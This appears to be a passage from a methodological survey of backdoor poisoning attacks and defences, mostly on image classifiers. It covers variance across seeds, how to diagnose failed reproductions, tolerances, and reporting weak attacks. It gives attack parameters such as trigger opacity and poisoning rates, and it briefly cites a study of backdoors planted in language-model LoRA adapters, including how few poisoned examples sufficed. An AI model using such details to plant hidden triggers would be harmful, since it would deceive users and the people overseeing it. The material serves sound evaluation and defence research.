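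A low score means that a defence's results are consistent, not that the defence works. A defence would score zero if it left ASR at 100% everywhere, or if it ruined every model's accuracy and happened to leave ASR at 0%. The three defences with scores near zero were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. On ImageNet-1K, the first two lost most or nearly all of their accuracy, and PDB never finished.

None of these scores can replace ASR and clean accuracy before and after the defence. A reader can compute DER or any other combination from those four figures, but cannot recover them from the DER.

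### The same complaints in 2020

Most of the survey's criticisms are at least five years old. In 2020, Veldanda and Garg named three common faults in defence papers: testing against too few attack settings, assuming too much about the trigger or the target label, and not testing against an attacker who adapts. They ran five defences against nine attacks and counted a defence as successful if the ASR was below 20%, a threshold they considered generous. No defence succeeded against all nine attacks; fine-pruning succeeded against one and STRIP against two.

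Their results also show why a failed run needs an explanation. They could run ABS, which looks for single neurons that control the backdoor, against only one attack, because the released program accepted only CIFAR-10 and one network. Another defence had to know the trigger's size and location in advance, so they marked five of the nine attacks as outside its scope, and it timed out on a sixth. A table of only the completed runs would have left out most of what they learned about that defence.

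Pang and colleagues ran defences on clean CIFAR-10 models as well as attacked ones, which most papers still don't do. The table compares BadNets with Latent Backdoor, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. All figures are changes in percentage points.

| Defence | ASR, BadNets | ASR, Latent Backdoor | Accuracy of a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing (averages predictions over noisy copies) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
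| Manifold projection (rebuilds the image with another network) | −6.0 | −42.6 | −11.2 |
| Fine-pruning | −82.9 | −27.6 | −0.1 |
| Adversarial retraining | −83.2 | −90.1 | −11.1 |

On BadNets alone, fine-pruning looks clearly better than adversarial retraining because it lowers ASR by almost the same amount without the loss of accuracy. On Latent Backdoor, the ranking on ASR is reversed. Pang and colleagues found a general trade-off between removing backdoors and keeping accuracy. The survey found the same trade-off, in a more extreme form, on ImageNet-1K.

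They also adapted IMC, an attack that optimises the trigger and the model together, to particular defences by adding each defence's procedure to the attacker's training. STRIP had detected 99% of the original IMC's triggered images while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. In one setting, the adapted attack reduced STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 percentage points, and against manifold projection it raised ASR by 80%. A low ASR after a defence shows only that the tested trigger no longer works reliably, and the model may still contain the backdoor.

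## Finding the cause when results disagree

If a paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 98% and a reproduction gets 91%, the gap may come from a fault or from chance. Ruling out chance takes less work than searching the code, so it comes first.

### Chance in the test set and in training

An ASR measured on a limited number of test images is an estimate, and another sample of images would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the estimate varies:

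Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Here p is the measured rate and N is the number of images. For an ASR of 95% on 9,000 images, the standard error is 0.23 percentage points. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so the result is uncertain by about half a percentage point either way.

Schwarzschild and colleagues use this formula for experiments with 100 trials, where a rate of 69% has a standard error of 4.6 points. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For example, 100 successes in 100 trials would give a standard error of zero. When they see fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, they set p to 1/2, which gives the largest possible standard error.

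Two people who test the same checkpoint on the same 9,000 images should get the same score, so sampling error can't explain a difference between their results.

Retraining can change the result far more. Tajalli and colleagues studied ten attacks on four datasets and three network architectures. Their main comparison covers 76 ResNet18 models: nine attacks at two poisoning rates on each dataset, plus DFBA, which has no poisoning rate. They trained each model once, with class 0 as the target.

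Retraining four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate with four more seeds tested how much the results depended on a single run. For BadNets, Blended and BppAttack, ASR varied by less than half a percentage point. For WaNet, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and two of the five runs had a weaker backdoor. Using class 1 or 2 as the target changed ASR by less than one percentage point for all four attacks.

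The main results table lists WaNet at 98.5%, so someone who repeated the experiment and got 63.6% might spend days looking for a bug that doesn't exist. WaNet was more stable in its original stability test, where eight models averaged 99.40%, so none can have scored below about 95%. The two studies used different networks and different shares of triggered images, and either difference could affect stability.

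Defences also add variation between runs. Abad and colleagues ran ten trials of each defence against BadNets, on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half.

A single seed often controls several random choices. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of language models, used one seed for the choice of poisoned examples, the starting weights and the order of the training data. Repeating such a run with new seeds shows how much the results vary in total, but not which choice causes the variation. To find out, the experimenter can keep the same poisoned examples and change only the training seed, then keep the training seed and change only the poisoned examples.

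### How many runs to make and what to report

A few runs can easily miss an occasional failure. The table gives the chance that every run looks strong, depending on how often the attack turns out weak.

| Share of runs that turn out weak | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 22% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

Five runs are a reasonable minimum for a main result. Ten are better if the first five differ by more than a few points, or if two methods have overlapping scores. Single runs are acceptable for scanning many settings, as long as the paper labels them as such.

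Single runs are less suited to locating a threshold. In the language-model study, the first sweep used one seed, and the ASR was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. This could reflect either a sharp threshold or a gradual rise with large variation between seeds, so a finer sweep with several seeds followed.

When testing a defence, training five backdoored models and running the defence twice on each shows whether the variation in results comes from the attack or the defence. Ten runs of the defence on one model would not show the variation between models.

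Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean, the standard deviation, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the runs) and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The coefficient of variation can mislead when a defence works well. A defence that reduces ASR to an average of 1% with a standard deviation of 1 point has a coefficient of 100%, while one that leaves ASR at an average of 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points has a coefficient of only 20%, even though the first defence is more dependable.

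The mean can also hide the fact that an attack succeeds in some runs and fails in others. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found this pattern when it attacked a small model that learns by matching images with captions.

The undefended results from Abad and colleagues may contain a similar case. For WaNet on MNIST with DenseNet-121, they report an average clean accuracy of 76.8% and an average ASR of 99.9%. One collapsed run in four would explain both averages. A model that gives every digit the target label would have a clean accuracy of about 10% and an ASR of 100%, and three runs with a clean accuracy of 99.1% and one with 9.8% average 76.8%. An attack that moderately damages the model in every run could also produce these averages. Publishing the score of every run would settle the question, and five runs take only one line.

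### Three comparisons that isolate a fault

If chance can't explain the gap, the next step is to replace the published files with one's own, one part at a time.

| What the experimenter uses | How closely the results should agree | What a mismatch implicates |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights and published data | Within a few hundredths of a point | Loading, preprocessing or the counting rule |
| Published data and own training | Within the variation between runs | Network, optimiser, schedule, augmentation or library versions |
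| Own data and own training | Within the variation between runs | Trigger, poison index, labels or poisoning rate |

The order of the comparisons matters because a mismatch can be traced to the newly replaced part only if the previous comparison succeeded. If the published weights give the wrong score, a retrained model will probably give the wrong score too, even if it was trained well.

BackdoorBench's model zoo has the files for the first two comparisons. Tajalli and colleagues released their ResNet18 models and poisoned data for every dataset except Tiny ImageNet, and their records include the seed, target class and poison index of each run.

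A mismatch when using the published weights and data can also mean that the published figure came from a different checkpoint, or that the measurement has a random element. For example, two of the scores Tajalli and colleagues use to measure how well triggered images blend in with clean ones depend on t-SNE, a randomised method for drawing a model's internal features as a flat map. They report that they computed the scores in their main tables before they fixed the t-SNE seed, so the released code won't reproduce those values exactly. One of the scores varied by 12% to 14% between t-SNE runs on the same features.

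**Published data and own training.** This comparison suits data-poisoning attacks. For a training-controlled attack such as WaNet, the nearest equivalent is to retrain the classifier with the published warping field. The last comparison then uses a new field.

If results disagree only when experimenters use their own data and train their own model, they can test both that model and the published one on both sets of triggered images. If the new model does well on the published images but badly on the new ones, the test trigger is wrong. If the published model does well on both sets and the new model does badly on both, the fault is in the training data. This works for fixed triggers, but two WaNet models with different warping fields would probably fail on each other's images even if both were correct.

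If no files are available, the experimenter can start from the paper's settings and change one at a time. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with four attacks after recreating each original experiment. Changing only the network to ResNet-18 lowered the success rate of HTBD, the hidden-trigger attack, from 69% to as little as 18%. Their benchmark tested every attack on the same images and classes, drawn from a seeded list, so that the choice couldn't favour any method.

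When a working script and a failing one differ in many settings, testing half the differences at once is faster than changing one setting at a time. If they differ in 16 settings, the experimenter can switch eight, see whether the fault remains, and repeat the process on the half that contains the cause. This finds a single faulty setting in four rounds. It can fail if two settings cause the problem in combination, and each round needs several runs if the attack's results vary between runs.

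### Common symptoms

| Symptom | Likely causes | Quickest check |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy, ASR at chance level (about 0.7% on CIFAR-10) | The test trigger differs from the training trigger, or the training set never received one | Run the model on the saved poisoned training images |
| ASR near 10% on CIFAR-10 after a defence | The script counts images from the target class | Count the triggered test images by true class |
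| High ASR on a model trained without poison | The trigger misleads any model, someone loaded the wrong file, or the model gives most images the target label | Count how many ordinary images get the target label, then compare the file's hash |
| Accuracy several points low | Wrong normalisation, network version, optimiser or schedule | Train a model without poison using the same code |
| ASR falls as the poisoning rate rises | More cover samples, a different trigger setting, or a fine-tuning defence | Count the triggered images by label at each rate |
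| Identical scores for different settings | The script reuses an old model or dataset | Compare the hashes of the saved files |

If a model trained without poison also scores several points below the published baseline, the problem is in the ordinary training rather than the trigger.

An ASR that falls as the poisoning rate rises is sometimes correct. Wu and colleagues found that without a defence, ASR on CIFAR-10 usually rose with the rate. After fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse, it first rose and then fell sharply. With defences that filter out suspicious training images, ASR mostly rose with the rate, probably because these defences miss more poisoned images when there are more to find. The first check is therefore whether the figures come from before or after a defence.

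In the results from Tajalli and colleagues, ASR falls without any defence for two "adaptive" attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend. These attacks weaken the link between the trigger and the target class so that triggered images don't stand out inside the model. The table gives their ASR on ResNet18.

| Attack and poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
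| Adap-Patch, 0.3% | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Adap-Patch, 5% | 30.1% | 66.7% | 41.6% | 20.2% |
| Adap-Blend, 0.3% | 87.9% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 54.4% |
| Adap-Blend, 5% | 53.9% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% |

Both attacks get weaker at the higher rate on CIFAR-10 and stronger on the other three datasets. Tajalli and colleagues describe the effectiveness of adaptive attacks as "less stable" but don't explain why it falls on CIFAR-10.

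Chance probably doesn't explain the disagreement over Adap-Patch. The team ran the attack 15 times on CIFAR-10 at a 0.3% poisoning rate, with three target classes, and the lowest attack success rate (ASR) was 71.5%. The 5% result comes from a single ResNet18 run, but ASR was also low on the other two networks, at 28.7% on VGG16 and 23.4% on ViT-Small.

One possible cause is Adap-Patch's use of cover samples. If their number rises with the poisoning rate, the model gets many more examples of the trigger without the target label. But this doesn't explain why the same rise would accompany a stronger attack on CIFAR-100. The settings may also differ between datasets or rates. A quick first test would be to count the triggered images by label in the released CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 data.

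### A worked diagnosis

Suppose an experimenter wants to reproduce the 94.8% ASR that Tajalli and colleagues report for Blended on CIFAR-10 at a 0.3% poisoning rate. The experimenter's model has normal clean accuracy but an ASR of only 71%. Apart from the published measurements, the figures in this example are invented.

1. **Chance.** Four more runs with new seeds score between 68% and 74%. The published figure comes from a single run and may be a little lucky, but it is 20 points above the best of the five.
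2. **Published weights and data.** The released model scores 94.8% on the released triggered images, so the experimenter's loading, preprocessing and counting are correct.
3. **Published data and own training.** Five models trained on the released poisoned dataset score between 93% and 96%. The training code is therefore also correct, and the fault must be in the experimenter's data.
4. **Poison index.** The experimenter rebuilds the dataset with the released index but their own trigger. ASR stays at about 71%, which rules out the choice of images.
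5. **Trigger.** The experimenter's original model scores 93% on the released triggered images, while the released model scores only 60% on the experimenter's. The experimenter's trigger is probably too faint.

The published measurements of trigger size show that the cause is a difference in opacity. On a scale from 0 to 1, Tajalli and colleagues measured a largest pixel change of 0.191 for Blended on CIFAR-10. An overlay with opacity α can't change any pixel by more than α, so their opacity must be at least 0.191 and is presumably 0.2. The largest change in the experimenter's images is 0.096, which suggests an opacity of 0.1.

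To confirm this, the experimenter changes only the opacity, to 0.2, and trains five more models, which average 94%. Without this step, the opacity would be only a plausible cause, since a dataset can contain more than one mistake.

Clean accuracy was normal throughout and gave no clue. At a 5% poisoning rate, ASR might not have given one either.

### Setting a tolerance in advance

An experimenter who decides what counts as a match after seeing the results can easily find a reason to accept a convenient result. The plan should therefore include the tolerance for a match, the number of runs and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.

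For retrained models, the tolerance depends on how much the runs vary. If the published figure comes from one run, and the experimenter has n runs with mean m and standard deviation s, then a standard 95% prediction interval for one more run is:

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The value of t comes from a statistical table and is larger for fewer runs. The interval extends about 5.0 standard deviations either side of the mean with three runs, 3.0 with five and 2.4 with ten. If five runs average 94.1% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the interval is about 91.7% to 96.5%, so a published 94.8% counts as a match.

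The formula assumes that the runs vary roughly symmetrically around their mean. This assumption fails near 100%, or when some runs succeed and others don't, as with WaNet. In those cases, a simple rule is better, such as requiring at least four of five runs to exceed 95%.

A tolerance based only on variation also makes it easier for unstable experiments to count as successful reproductions. With a standard deviation of 15 points and five runs, almost any published result would fall inside the interval. The plan should therefore set the largest difference acceptable in practice, perhaps 3 points. If the interval is wider than that, the result is inconclusive and the experiment needs more runs.

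Success counts based on a pass mark need similar care. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) tested defences on 24 CIFAR-10 scenarios. One of them, Spectral Signatures, succeeded in 9 scenarios after 200 epochs of training, compared with 1 after 100. Results for the other defences were largely unchanged. With a pass mark of 1%, a drop in ASR from 1.1% to 0.9% turns a failure into a success. Publishing the ASR for each scenario shows how much the results changed, which a count of successes doesn't.

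For an attack, a reasonable standard for success has four parts:

- Clean accuracy and ASR both fall within the tolerance, with the same counting rule as the paper.
- A model trained without poison doesn't respond to the trigger in the same way.
- The paper's main comparison still holds, for example that one attack is stronger than another.
- The report specifies which files came from the original authors.

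The last part tells readers how much of the work was a rerun and how much a reimplementation.

### Attacks that stay weak

Some attacks won't reach their published strength even after all these checks, so it helps to decide beforehand when to stop, for example after running the official code and asking its authors about missing settings. The experimenter should still report these attacks, with the ASR of every run and the settings tried. The report should conclude only that the attack didn't reach its published strength under those settings, not that it doesn't work.

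Leaving out weak results can inflate an attack's average success rate (ASR). At a 0.3% poisoning rate, Adap-Patch has an average ASR of 24% over the four datasets in the table. Without the three datasets where it failed, the reported ASR would be 92%.

Tajalli and colleagues kept their weak results but marked every ASR below 60%, along with the other measurements that a failed backdoor might distort. The marks matter because the study measured how visible each attack is in the image, the model's internal features and its weights. A backdoor that the model never learned leaves few traces, so a failed attack can look like a well-hidden one.

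They then repeated the analysis without the weak models. A 60% cut-off excluded 15 of the 76 models, and an 80% cut-off excluded 25. The least visible attack in each of the three places stayed the same. But Adap-Patch, the least visible in the model's features, had only one of its eight models left at the 80% cut-off, so the team trained this version 14 more times. Of the 15 models, 13 reached at least 80%, and all 15 were less visible than the comparison models on two of the three feature measures.

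The same approach works for defences. An average over all attacks summarises the whole experiment, and an average over only the attacks whose ASR exceeded a stated threshold before the defence measures how well the defence removes working backdoors.
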